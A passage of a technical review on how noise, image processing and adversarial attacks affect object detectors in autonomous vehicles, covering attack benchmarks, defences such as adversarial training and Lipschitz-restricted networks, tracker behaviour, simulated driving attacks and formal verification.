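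They tested Faster R-CNN at seven strengths from 0.25 to 16 on BDD100K, the Berkeley DeepDrive collection that also supplied the YOLOv4 street photograph. All four types of TOG attack (the fourth maximises the ordinary loss) lowered the average precision at every strength, and stronger changes lowered it further. Fabrication did slightly less harm than the others. Gaussian noise and black and white specks did not affect the score up to ε = 4 and affected it only slightly beyond that. The contrast was sharper on PASCAL VOC, where the attacks had brought the score close to zero at ε = 4, while random noise did no measurable harm up to ε = 2.

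This is the clearest evidence that the strength of a change has little to do with the damage it does. The result is also what we would expect if the border were nearly flat. However, average precision does not show whether random noise made individual objects disappear. Faster R-CNN is not a YOLO model, and the group had modified its output layer.

The weakest attack, at ε = 0.25, would not survive being saved as an ordinary image file, because rounding would restore the original picture exactly. The drop in accuracy at that strength therefore shows only how sensitive the network is to small changes in its input.

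The group mainly wanted to build an alarm for altered images. Most networks have one output per class, but theirs gives each class a code word of ones and zeros, and an inconsistent code word suggests that something has disturbed the image. On PASCAL VOC, with the alarm set to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, it caught about 84% of fabrication attacks but only 1.7% of vanishing attacks, fewer than the 5% that flagging images at random would have caught. The alarm examines the objects in the output, and after a successful vanishing attack the detector classifies the object as background with high confidence. Vanishing attacks are the most dangerous of the attacks for a car, and the alarm is least able to catch them.

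### Procedural noise against YOLOv3

An attacker does not always need the gradient. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) used patterns from computer graphics, where artists generate textures such as clouds or marble from a formula. One, Perlin noise, blends random slopes between the points of a grid. Another, Gabor noise, scatters many copies of a small striped patch. Four numbers, such as the width of the bands, determine how each pattern looks.

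The group drew 1,000 patterns of each type at random, limited their changes to 16 grey levels and added each pattern to the same 1,000 COCO photographs. They made the patterns without using YOLOv3 or adapting them to individual photographs. Even so, three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved YOLOv3's mAP, and the worst Gabor pattern reduced it to 0.09. When the group instead applied the strongest random noise allowed, moving every value up or down by 16 levels, the mAP stayed at about 0.34.

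For people, the largest class in these photographs, precision rose slightly while recall fell a great deal, so the detector was missing more people, not adding false detections. Patterns with finer bands did more harm, which fits the finding by Yin and colleagues that networks rely on fine detail.

A change of 16 grey levels is visible, and regular bands are probably easier to notice than grain of the same strength, so this experiment did not test imperceptible noise. It matters because harmful patterns were common among textures not fitted to the detector, although they are extremely rare among purely random patterns.

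### A common test for attacks

By 2026 researchers had published dozens of attacks on detectors, but Winter and colleagues found that the results were almost impossible to compare. The studies used different photographs and measures of success, and they defined ε differently. In one attack ε limited the total change to each pixel value, while in another it limited only the change made in each step. A third attack, with ε set to 5, changed pixel values by up to 7 grey levels.

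Their benchmark tests every attack on detectors trained on COCO and evaluated on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, where a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. Besides mAP, the group calculated two scores to distinguish the kinds of failure. APloc treats all classes as one, so it measures whether the detector still finds objects, regardless of the labels it gives them. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of all real objects that have a well-placed box with the right label.

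They also used LPIPS to measure how different the altered picture looks from the original. LPIPS feeds both pictures to an image classifier and calculates how far apart its internal features are. Identical pictures score 0. Earlier research had found that LPIPS matches people's judgements better than simple pixel differences do. From examples, the group estimated that changes with an LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly perceptible and that those above 0.3 leave visible traces, but they did not test this with participants.

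| Attack | Aim | Largest change to a value (grey levels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | Mislabelling | 10 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | Mislabelling | 44 | 0.13 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | Any failure | 7 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | Fabrication | 90 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | Mislabelling | 56 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | Mislabelling | 30 | 0.40 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that the largest change to a single value is a poor guide to what people see. The two mildest attacks support this conclusion, since CAA changes some values four times as much as EBAD but has nearly the same LPIPS. OSFD, the example they favour, is less convincing. PASCAL VOC pictures are at most 500 pixels on each side, so a change limited to 7 grey levels cannot have a Euclidean length above 7 × √750,000 ≈ 6,060, but the reported average is 8,256. The software resized the pictures for the attack and then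 restored their original size before the measurement, which alone alters an image. Some of OSFD's LPIPS score therefore probably comes from resizing rather than the attack.

None of the four attacks is designed purely to make objects vanish, because the group found no recent attack of that kind with published code. Their scores still show how much the type of failure matters. Before any attack, YOLOv3 correctly detected 85.8% of the objects. EBAD at ε = 30 reduced this to 42.0%, but APloc fell only from 79.6 to 64.1, so many of the lost objects still had a box, but with the wrong label, and a planning program might still brake for them.

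Under OSFD, YOLOv3's mAP fell from 75.8 to 6.6, but a quarter of the objects still had a correct box. Many false boxes probably ranked above the correct ones and lowered the precision. Average scores can therefore exaggerate the loss of objects under an attack, and they can also hide it under random noise.

### Attacks computed on another detector

Someone without access to a detector's weights can compute the change on a different detector and hope that it also works on the target. The next table gives the share of mAP that each detector lost in the benchmark. The name in brackets is the detector used to compute each attack. CAA used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together.

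| Detector | Original mAP | CAA, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 30 (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 83.8% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 89.0% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 23.9% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 5.6% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DINO | 89.6 | 0.7% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

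OSFD transfers to other detectors much better than the mislabelling attacks do. It distorts the features inside the network instead of the final scores, and different detectors seem to share many of those features. Only DINO, a recent transformer detector, largely withstood it.

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors. The table supports a narrower claim, since DETR, an older transformer, lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD. DINO may have held up better because of its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. DINO has a large version of the Swin backbone, and the Mask R-CNN in this test has a small one. OSFD did far more harm to DINO when computed on that Mask R-CNN (40.2%) than on Faster R-CNN (15.4%), which has a different backbone. An attack computed on a model more similar to DINO might do even more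 harm. The group never computed an attack on DINO itself, so DINO's good results do not show how small a change could make it fail.

Older attacks transfer poorly between models. The TOG vanishing attack cut the mAP of one copy of YOLOv3 from 78.7 to 17.2. On a second copy, taken from another software library, the same attack only lowered mAP from 75.8 to 66.9. Resizing the altered pictures can weaken an attack just as much. The AFOG attack reduced DETR to 13.2 mAP, but returning the pictures to their original size brought it back up to 66.6.

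### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means training a detector on attacked images with the correct labels. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 this way and tested it against all the attacks. The table gives mAP.

| Images used for retraining | Clean images | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images only | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
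| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on the mixture of the two attacks worked best overall. It recovered most of the lost accuracy against all three attacks and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 3 points. The group attributes this to one attack mainly disrupting how the detector locates objects and the other how it labels them. They also found that training entirely on attacked images worked better than adding clean ones. With CAA, reducing the share of attacked images from 100% to 25% raised accuracy by 2 points on clean images but lowered it by 30 points against OSFD. In the underwater tests with random noise, by contrast, 10% noisy images worked better than 66%.

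These recoveries would probably be smaller against an attacker who adapts to the retrained detectors. The tests appear to have used images computed against the original YOLOv3, and the results for the two copies of YOLOv3 show how much an attack can weaken when the weights change. Even retraining on clean images alone raised mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the better match between the training and test photographs, but using attacks computed against the old weights would have the same effect. The detector retrained on OSFD scored slightly higher on pictures attacked with CAA at ε = 10 (73.9) than on clean ones (73.5), which would be unlikely if the attack had been computed against its new weights.

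Lébé and colleagues used each detector's own weights to attack it, and adversarial training looks much less effective in their results than in the benchmark. It raised SSD's mAP under a vanishing attack from 0.9 to 33.1 but lowered its clean mAP from 78.7 to 64.1. The average change to a pixel was at most 2.5 grey levels. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the detectors and attacks differ, but an engineer should expect results closer to theirs if the attacker knows the defence.

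Protection against one kind of attack does not guarantee protection against another. Co and colleagues tested an image classifier trained on gradient-based attacks computed on several networks. One Perlin noise pattern still caused it to mislabel 45.9% of photographs, compared with 58.2% for the same classifier without that training.

### Limiting how strongly a detector can react

LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues presented in July 2026, does not use attacked images in training. It restricts the network itself through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can grow on its way to the output:

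‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

If L is 1 and a box's raw score is 2 above the value it needs to pass the threshold, no change with a Euclidean length below 2 can push the score below that value. Nobody can calculate L exactly for a large network, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit, so if no layer enlarges a change, neither does the whole network.

The group built LipSSD by rebuilding most of SSD from layers of this kind. They chose SSD because parts of current YOLO models are harder to restrict, and restricting the attention layers of transformers remains an open problem. LipSSD does not guarantee that an object will still be detected after the image is changed, because the part that computes the box coordinates, the threshold and NMS are all unrestricted. A second version, SLipSSD, has looser limits, which makes it more accurate on ordinary images.

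Lébé and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale, to 3 for PASCAL VOC and 1 for KITTI and LARD. These limits correspond to a root mean square change per pixel value of 1.5 and 0.14 grey levels, respectively. KITTI contains road scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. LARD contains simulated views from approaching aircraft, usually with one very small runway per image.

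| Images | Detector | Clean mAP | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 21.1 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 66.5 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 24.4 | 34.8 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 |

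On the road scenes, SLipSSD was as accurate as SSD on clean images and lost under 4 points to the vanishing attack, compared with 47 for SSD. When the group tripled the length of the change, SSD fell to 1.6 mAP, SLipSSD to 43.2 and LipSSD to 64.9. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and more varied pictures, LipSSD lost 22 points of clean accuracy in exchange for its robustness. The restrictions rule out starting from a network already trained on a larger dataset, which may explain part of that loss.

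The runway detectors remained fragile. The length limit applies to the whole image, so an attack can concentrate the entire change on one tiny runway, whereas in a street scene it has to cover several objects. The same restrictions worked better on FCOS, another single-pass detector. For runways under the vanishing attack, they raised its mAP from 5.2 to 82.4 but lowered it by nearly 8 points on clean images.

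On PASCAL VOC, the restrictions combined with adversarial training beat adversarially trained SSD by 15 points under mislabelling, the figure Lébé and colleagues highlight, but by less than 2 under vanishing. Training takes about twice as long, but the finished detector runs at the usual speed, which makes the method attractive for vehicles. However, the PASCAL VOC results suggest that it does not yet suit detectors with many classes.

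### Can anyone do this to a camera?

RAND, an American research organisation, has objected that an attacker can rarely write noise into a camera's data. Changing every pixel by a calculated amount requires access to the data between the sensor and the detector. Someone with that access could replace the whole picture or delete a pedestrian from the list of boxes, and would have little reason to limit the changes to a few grey levels unless someone was checking the images.

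Computation time is another obstacle. In the benchmark, computing the change for one image took 17 seconds with EBAD, 44 with OSFD and 84 with CAA. On that hardware, these attacks were 500 to 2,500 times too slow to keep up with a camera that records 30 images a second. An attacker can instead prepare a single pattern for all images, as PhantomSponges does, but this pattern reduced the detectors' mAP by only 2% to 19% in the benchmark and was among the coarser changes. The results for AFOG show that even ordinary resizing can undo much of an attack.

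Most of these experiments are therefore far-fetched as a description of what criminals might do to a moving car. Stickers and printed patterns are more practical, but they are visible, and the benchmark leaves them out. The experiments are more realistic where outsiders supply the images as files, because they then control every pixel and can take as long as they like.

The usual reply is that these tests measure how close failures lie, which matters even where nobody attacks. This is right, but the distances need careful interpretation. The vanishing attack on KITTI used changes with a length of up to 1. If the nearest failure is that far away, behind a flat boundary, Gaussian noise with σ = 8 grey levels would have to reach 32 standard deviations in that direction, which has a probability below 1 in 10²⁰⁰. For such noise to hide an object once in a million images, the failure has to lie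 within about 0.15. An attack that succeeds at a length of 1 therefore does not show that a camera's random noise is dangerous.

The same attack at much smaller lengths would be more informative. A tester could find the shortest change that hides each pedestrian and treat pedestrians hidden by a change shorter than 0.15 as at risk from ordinary noise. Lébé and colleagues did part of this for runways by increasing the length gradually from zero, and SSD lost most of its accuracy early on. But they measured mAP, not the length needed to hide each runway.

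Failures further away than 0.15 can still matter, because not all of a camera's faults are random. Compression, sharpening and electrical interference produce regular patterns, in which changes to neighbouring pixels are related and need not cancel out. The procedural noise experiment shows that a regular pattern can do great harm even if no one designed it for the detector. However, cameras do not produce Perlin noise, and these studies did not test whether real interference comes close to a harmful pattern. Until someone does, a short distance to failure is a reason to examine a detector more closely, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the detector will fail.

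A long distance can overstate a detector's robustness, because an attack only finds failures that its search can reach. On KITTI, the vanishing attack barely affected LipSSD, which kept 75.9 mAP, but an attack on the class scores at the same strength reduced it to 65.3.

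## Cameras, video and whole vehicles

Optimised changes need an attacker, but ordinary capture and processing also change images. The sensor measures light imperfectly, the camera compresses the image, and the car's computer decodes and resizes it. Each step can alter pixel values by amounts that a viewer would not notice.

### Noise inside the camera

A camera sensor measures brightness by collecting electrons that light releases in each pixel. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so two exposures of the same wall give slightly different counts. This photon noise follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a count that averages N electrons has a standard deviation of √N. The electronics add read noise, which has about the same strength r in bright and dark pixels. Because variances add, the total is

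σ = √(N + r²) electrons

The same camera can produce invisible noise at noon and obvious grain after dark. For example, a camera with a read noise of 3 electrons might record a pixel as mid-grey, at level 128, both by day and at night. By day the pixel might collect 5,000 electrons, on a scale where 10,000 electrons correspond to level 255. Its noise is √5,009 ≈ 71 electrons, or 1.8 grey levels. At night the pixel might collect only 100 electrons, and the camera amplifies the signal so that 200 electrons correspond to level 255. The noise drops to √109 ≈ 10 electrons, but this amounts to 13 grey levels.

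Gaussian noise with a single σ is only a rough model of camera noise. Within one picture, photon noise is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones, at least before the camera adjusts the tones. At very low electron counts it is also asymmetric, because a count can't fall below zero. A pixel that collects 4 electrons on average collects none in about 2% of exposures. Some faults, such as a pixel that always reads too bright, don't change from one frame to the next.

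The camera's software then spreads errors between pixels. Most colour sensors record only one colour per pixel, and the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so an error in one pixel affects the pixels around it. Noise filters also smear errors into larger blotches. Neighbouring pixels therefore share much of their error. Shrinking a picture averages these pixels but cannot cancel the error they share, so it removes less real noise than simulated noise.

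### Compression and one-pixel shifts

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. If the step is 16, rounding changes the strength by at most 8, which changes no pixel by more than 2 grey levels. But the errors of all 64 patterns add up, and faint patterns round to zero. The lost patterns are often the fine details that Yin and colleagues' classifiers could use and people could barely see. Video compression also builds most frames from earlier ones, so an error can persist for many frames.

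Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel is even harder to notice, but where a dark coat at level 40 meets a bright wall at level 200, it changes the values at the edge by 160 levels, far outside any bound ε in the attack experiments. The detector's boxes should move by one pixel and its scores should stay the same.

Many networks can't do this exactly, because they shrink their internal picture in stages by keeping only some positions, such as every second one. After a shift, different parts of the pedestrian fall on the positions that the network keeps, so it computes a slightly different score. In a YOLO model with cells of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels lines the picture up with all three grids again. Apart from effects at the image border, this gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 alignments. A tester could run the detector on all of them and count how often it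 misses a pedestrian, whereas there are too many possible noise patterns to test them all.

### One image file, two sets of pixels

Engineers often train a detector on one kind of computer and run it on another, whose software may turn the same image file into different pixel values. *SysNoise* (2023) measured how such mismatches affect more than 20 models, including detectors tested on COCO.

Some mismatches arise before the image reaches the network. Image libraries use different shortcuts to turn JPEG's wave patterns back into pixels, so the benchmark compares four decoders. It also compares 11 resizing routines from two libraries, since even routines with the same name can give different results. Colour conversion also causes mismatches. Many video chips use a format called NV12, which takes 12 bits per pixel instead of 24 because four neighbouring pixels share one pair of colour values.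 Converting an NV12 image back to red, green and blue does not restore the original values exactly.

Other mismatches arise inside the network or after it. A car's chip may store the network's numbers with 16 or 8 bits instead of 32, or use a different method to enlarge its feature maps. Some hardware also adds 1 when it converts the network's output into box coordinates. If this makes an otherwise perfect box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, its IoU is 0.97 for a pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels, but 0.85 for a distant pedestrian of 8 by 20 pixels.

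In the worst case, such mismatches lowered accuracy by 10.67% for detectors and 9.97% for classifiers. The paper rates the effect of resizing images and enlarging internal feature maps as "very high", decoders as "high", and colour conversion as "middle". Niżeniec and colleagues found a much larger effect from resizing, but their images had strong specks.

*SysNoise* reports that adversarial training and more varied training images helped little, although larger models of the same family were usually more robust. Unlike sensor noise, a decoder's errors are the same every time, so an engineer can repeat the accuracy test with the exact software and chip that the car will use. Engineers could go further and train a separate model for every chip, but *SysNoise* describes this as impractical.

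### Flicker from one frame to the next

Consecutive images from a fixed camera show nearly the same scene, so a stable detector should report nearly the same objects. Tung, Kelleher and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras in Variable Ambient Lighting*, using 180 images from three public cameras, taken one second apart. They compared YOLO's object counts with human counts for each image.

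At a street café, one person was in view from the 22nd to the 34th second, but YOLO's count varied between zero, one and two. In an alley in New York, two cars were present from the 13th to the 34th second, but YOLO sometimes detected only one.

The experiment shows flicker but does not isolate its cause. Within a second, a person can turn or step behind a chair, and the light can change. Comparing totals can also hide errors that cancel out. The 2018 version of YOLO was much weaker than current versions, so it probably scored more objects close to the threshold.

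The same group examined images from the same kind of camera over 24 hours. YOLO found 80% of the cars by day and 12% at night, and 60% of the people by day and 6% at night. One black pickup truck did not move all evening. YOLO detected it with a confidence of 0.80 at 8 p.m. and 0.64 at 9 p.m., then missed it at 10 p.m. The 9 p.m. detection already counted as a miss by the usual rule, because the IoU had fallen from 0.67 to 0.36. A monitor that checked only the confidence score would not have flagged it. Darkness reduces contrast as well as adding noise, so these figures can't be attributed to noise alone.

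### Hologram

Comparisons like these require people to label the images. According to Ansys Advantage (2020), the magazine of a simulation software company, labelling one hour of driving footage takes about 800 hours of work. Edge Case Research, a company that Philip Koopman co-founded, therefore built Hologram, which searches unlabelled video for weak detections.

Hologram runs the video through the detector once, changes each frame slightly and runs the changed video through again. It then compares the two sets of boxes frame by frame. Small differences are normal. Hologram marks a larger disturbance in orange as a weak detection and an apparent miss in red. An analyst can also check earlier and later frames. If a box flickers orange for several frames and then stays stable, the object was there all along and the detector was at first detecting it only weakly.

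Koopman's keynote summary, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), describes the changes as "modest amounts of noise". The magazine mentions blurring and sharpening mild enough that a person would still recognise the objects, so "noise" here seems to mean any small change, not just random grain. Some of the changes may well be visible.

The tool is most useful for finding situations in which a detector fails repeatedly. Koopman's slides, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), give examples of failures that depend on context, including a person missed next to a light pole and another missed in front of a dark vehicle. Each failure would last as long as the person stayed in that spot.

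However, comparing two runs won't reveal a pedestrian the detector misses in both, unless it finds the pedestrian in earlier or later frames. A difference can also be an improvement, like the car that YOLOv4 found only after Hu and colleagues had added noise. According to Ansys Advantage, the search for weaknesses is 30 times as fast as manual analysis, but Ansys sells a product based on Hologram. Neither company's account gives the share of objects that the detector missed because of the changes. The published noise studies also lack this figure, which Hologram's method could supply.

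NRTK, a newer software package from the company Kitware, offers similar tests. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, present it as a complement to field data, which they still call the gold standard.

### How long a tracker can bridge a gap

A missed object in one frame often has no effect on the driving. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a tracker follows each object from frame to frame. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be now from its earlier position and speed. The software matches these predictions with the detector's new boxes by IoU, and the filter then corrects its estimate. When no box matches, the tracker can rely on its prediction for a few frames. A second sensor, such as lidar, can also fill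 the gap. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so noise in the camera's picture doesn't affect it.

How much a tracker helps depends on whether misses come singly or in streaks. Suppose that it drops an object after five missed frames in a row. Let p be the share of frames in which the detector misses the object, and q the probability that a miss follows a miss. A streak starts in a share p(1 − q) of the frames, and four more misses must follow, so

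drops per frame = p · (1 − q) · q⁴

The table gives the average time between drops for an object that stays in view of a camera taking 15 images a second. It compares independent misses, where q equals p, with persistent misses, where q is 0.8.

| Share of frames missed | Independent misses | Persistent misses (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 hours | 8 seconds |
| 1% | 21 years | 81 seconds |

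Two detectors that each miss an object in 10% of frames can thus differ by a factor of about 900 in how often the car loses track of it. Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 1% makes these losses about 90,000 times rarer if misses are independent, but only ten times rarer if they still persist across frames to the same degree.

Photon noise changes with every frame, so the misses it causes should be mostly independent, and a tracker bridges such misses well. This fails for an object close to the threshold. In the simple model used earlier, noise hides an object with a score of 0.26 in 37% of frames. Even if these misses are independent, the tracker drops the object about every 15 seconds. An object with a score of 0.31 disappears in 2.3% of frames, and the tracker drops it once in four months. Haze, a dirty lens or a mismatched decoder affects every frame in much the same way, so the misses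 they cause are likely to persist.

Jha and colleagues measured such streaks by driving a simulated car by hand for ten minutes and recording how many frames in a row YOLOv3 missed each object. They counted any box with an IoU below 0.6 as a miss. The streak lengths followed an exponential distribution. Streaks of 14 frames for pedestrians and 48 for vehicles were within the 99th percentile, so at least one streak in a hundred was that long. For that distribution, q must be at least 0.01^(1/13) = 0.70 for pedestrians and 0.01^(1/47) = 0.91 for vehicles.

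YOLOv3's misses therefore came in streaks even without added noise, so a calculation that treats frames as independent would have been far too optimistic. The exact values may not hold on real roads, because an IoU of 0.6 is a strict requirement and a simulated street does not look quite like the photographs YOLOv3 was trained on.

### Attacks on a moving car

Researchers test the detector alone more often than the whole chain from camera to brakes. Li and Yang note in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that the effect of perception noise on driving is "far less explored" than the accuracy of the perception software.

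Jha and colleagues tested their attack software, RoboTack, on a complete driving system in simulation. The system was Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, which used lidar as well as a camera in this test. RoboTack changes the camera's images. It picks the closest pedestrian or vehicle, predicts how the distance to it will change, and attacks only when a short disturbance would be dangerous. The group describes the pixel changes as almost invisible.

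Some attacks make the detector miss an object, while others shift the object's box a little further sideways in each frame until the car's tracking shows it leaving its lane. The second kind exploits the Kalman filter's assumption that a detector's position errors average out to zero. Errors that all point the same way don't cancel, so they move the filter's position estimate with them. Each shift stays within one standard deviation of YOLOv3's normal error, so no single frame looks suspicious.

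The table gives the median number of consecutive frames that RoboTack altered and the share of runs that ended in an accident. For the last column, the same kind of attack started at a random moment and lasted 15 to 85 frames.

| Attack | Frames altered | Duration | Accidents, chosen moment | Accidents, random moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian vanishes | 14 | 0.9 s | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Pedestrian seems to leave the lane | 32 | 2.1 s | 84.1% | 3.5% |
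| Vehicle vanishes | 48 | 3.2 s | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Vehicle seems to leave the lane | 65 | 4.3 s | 17.3% | 2.8% |

Hiding a crossing pedestrian for less than a second was enough to have serious consequences. At 45 km/h, the car covered about 12 metres in that time. Vehicles were harder to hide because the lidar detected them from further away than pedestrians. The lidar did not detect a distant pedestrian, and because the two sensors disagreed, the car took longer to add the pedestrian to its model of the scene. A second sensor therefore helps only with objects it can detect itself.

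Some of the runs counted as accidents might have ended as near misses. The simulator stops when the car comes within 4 metres of an obstacle, so the group counted a run as an accident when the free distance exceeded the stopping distance by less than 4 metres.

The 14 frames are also not a safe limit for ordinary misses, and not every gap of this length is dangerous. RoboTack's attacks were timed for the worst moment. Attacks at random moments caused far fewer accidents, even though most lasted longer than 14 frames. In another 131 runs in mixed traffic, the object and the type of attack were also random, and none of the runs ended in an accident. Still, the accident rate was 10.4% when a pedestrian vanished at a random moment, which is high enough to suggest that long streaks of misses are dangerous even without an attacker if they happen while someone is crossing the road.

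Persistence also decided the outcome in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, February 2026), a simulator study. The researchers put a picture of a red camellia on pedestrians' T-shirts, altered so that a detector would take it for a stop sign. They computed the picture on YOLOv5 and tested it on a different driving program in the simulator CARLA. The attack is meant to add a false object rather than hide a real one. The picture is plainly visible, but a passer-by would see only a flower.

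When one pedestrian wore the whole picture on a shirt, the car never made the intended stop in ten runs. The picture was too small, since the same picture at the size of a real stop sign did stop the car. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the picture also failed to stop the car when they stood still. When they walked at about the car's speed, which kept them in view for longer, the car came to a full stop in up to 50% of the runs.

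Ten runs are too few to rule out an attack that sometimes works. An attack that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten runs in about 6% of such experiments, so the attack may be more dangerous with a single pedestrian than the result suggests. But the difference between standing and walking fits the tracker calculation well, because the detector's error affected the outcome only when it lasted.

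### Driving tests with visible changes

Other studies change the images throughout a drive without optimising the changes. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 types of image change from earlier research and kept 32 that leave a valid driving scene. Their list includes Gaussian noise, Poisson noise and JPEG errors as well as blur, snow and black rectangles. They tested two programs, one that labels every pixel of a road scene and one that keeps a car in its lane and at a suitable speed.

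Every type of change caused failures, both in the programs' direct output and in simulated driving. The group set the maximum strength of each change at the last level where they could still understand the scene, and divided the range below it into five steps. Most of the changes were therefore clearly visible, so a failure somewhere in this range is little evidence that faint noise would cause one. The study shows that errors under Gaussian noise or compression can carry through to the steering when the disturbance lasts. Neither program was an object detector, so whether a car would fail to detect a pedestrian remains untested here.

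Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), translated detection into metres. A car approaches a stop sign and has to recognise it while there is still room to stop. With the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f between tyres and road, the stopping distance in metres is

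stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

At 48 km/h (30 mph) and with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (0.25). Each further second without a detection adds 13 metres. At 15 frames a second, a five-frame gap in detection adds 4.5 metres and a 14-frame gap adds 12.5 metres, nearly half the dry stopping distance.

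The group ran five detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, on each image and averaged their scores for the stop sign. A score below 0.20 counted as zero. The group considered the car's approach safe if the average was above a chosen limit before the car reached the stopping distance. It treated the standard deviation of the five scores, which measures how much the detectors disagree, as a sign of uncertainty.

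Fog and a low sun did the most harm. Covering part of the sign also made the detectors less reliable, more so in bad weather, and distance made everything harder. These changes are all visible, so the results don't directly show how imperceptible noise affects detectors. Most of the results come from CARLA, with recordings from a test vehicle as a check.

The average over five detectors can also hide one detector's failure. If four of them give the sign a score of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, scoring 0, the mean is still 0.72. A car that uses only the fifth detector would drive through. The standard deviation of 0.36 would show that the detectors disagree, but not which one is wrong.

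The stopping distance would also be a useful measure for faint noise, though, if it were measured for a single detector. A tester could replace the fog with realistic camera noise, repeat the approach many times and record the distance at which the detector starts to detect the sign consistently. If noise shortens that distance from 60 metres to 55, a car at 48 km/h can still stop on wet asphalt, but a reduction from 52 to 47 metres would leave it too little room.

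## Proofs that no change within a bound hides an object

A driving test covers only the images that occur in it, and an attack finds only the failures its search can reach. If neither turns up a failure, a harmful change may still exist. Formal verification tries to settle the matter with a mathematical proof. For one image x₀ and one pedestrian in it, the statement to prove is:

for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, the detector returns a correct box for this pedestrian

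The statement concerns a single object, so a lost detection cannot be hidden in an average over many objects. Even at ε = 1/255, there are far too many altered images within the bound to check one by one, so the verifier, the software that searches for the proof, has to treat them all at once. It can end with a proof, a counterexample (an altered image on which the detector fails), or no answer, which does not mean that the detector is unsafe.

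### Interval bounds on two neurons

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces every pixel value x₀ with the range from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), this takes only two passes through the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds.

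Take a network with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5 in the original image, and a generous ε of 0.1. It has two neurons and one score:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

The step that replaces negative values with zero is called ReLU and is common in neural networks. Suppose the detector reports the object if the score s is at least 0.75. Both pixel values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. IBP subtracts the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁ and gets a lower bound of 0.6 for s. This is below 0.75, so it doesn't prove that the detector always reports the object.

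In fact the score never falls below 0.8. For h₁ to be 0.8, both pixel values must be 0.4, but for h₂ to be 0.2, x₁ must be 0.6. IBP combines two worst cases that cannot happen together, because it bounds each neuron separately even though both depend on the same pixels.

Better methods keep track of this dependence. CROWN, the basis of several current verifiers, bounds each neuron by a weighted sum of the pixel values. In the example, h₂ is never more than (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1, so the score is at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.7. This bound is tighter but still too low. A third method, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is 2x₂, and otherwise it is x₁ + x₂. Both are at least 0.8, which completes the proof.

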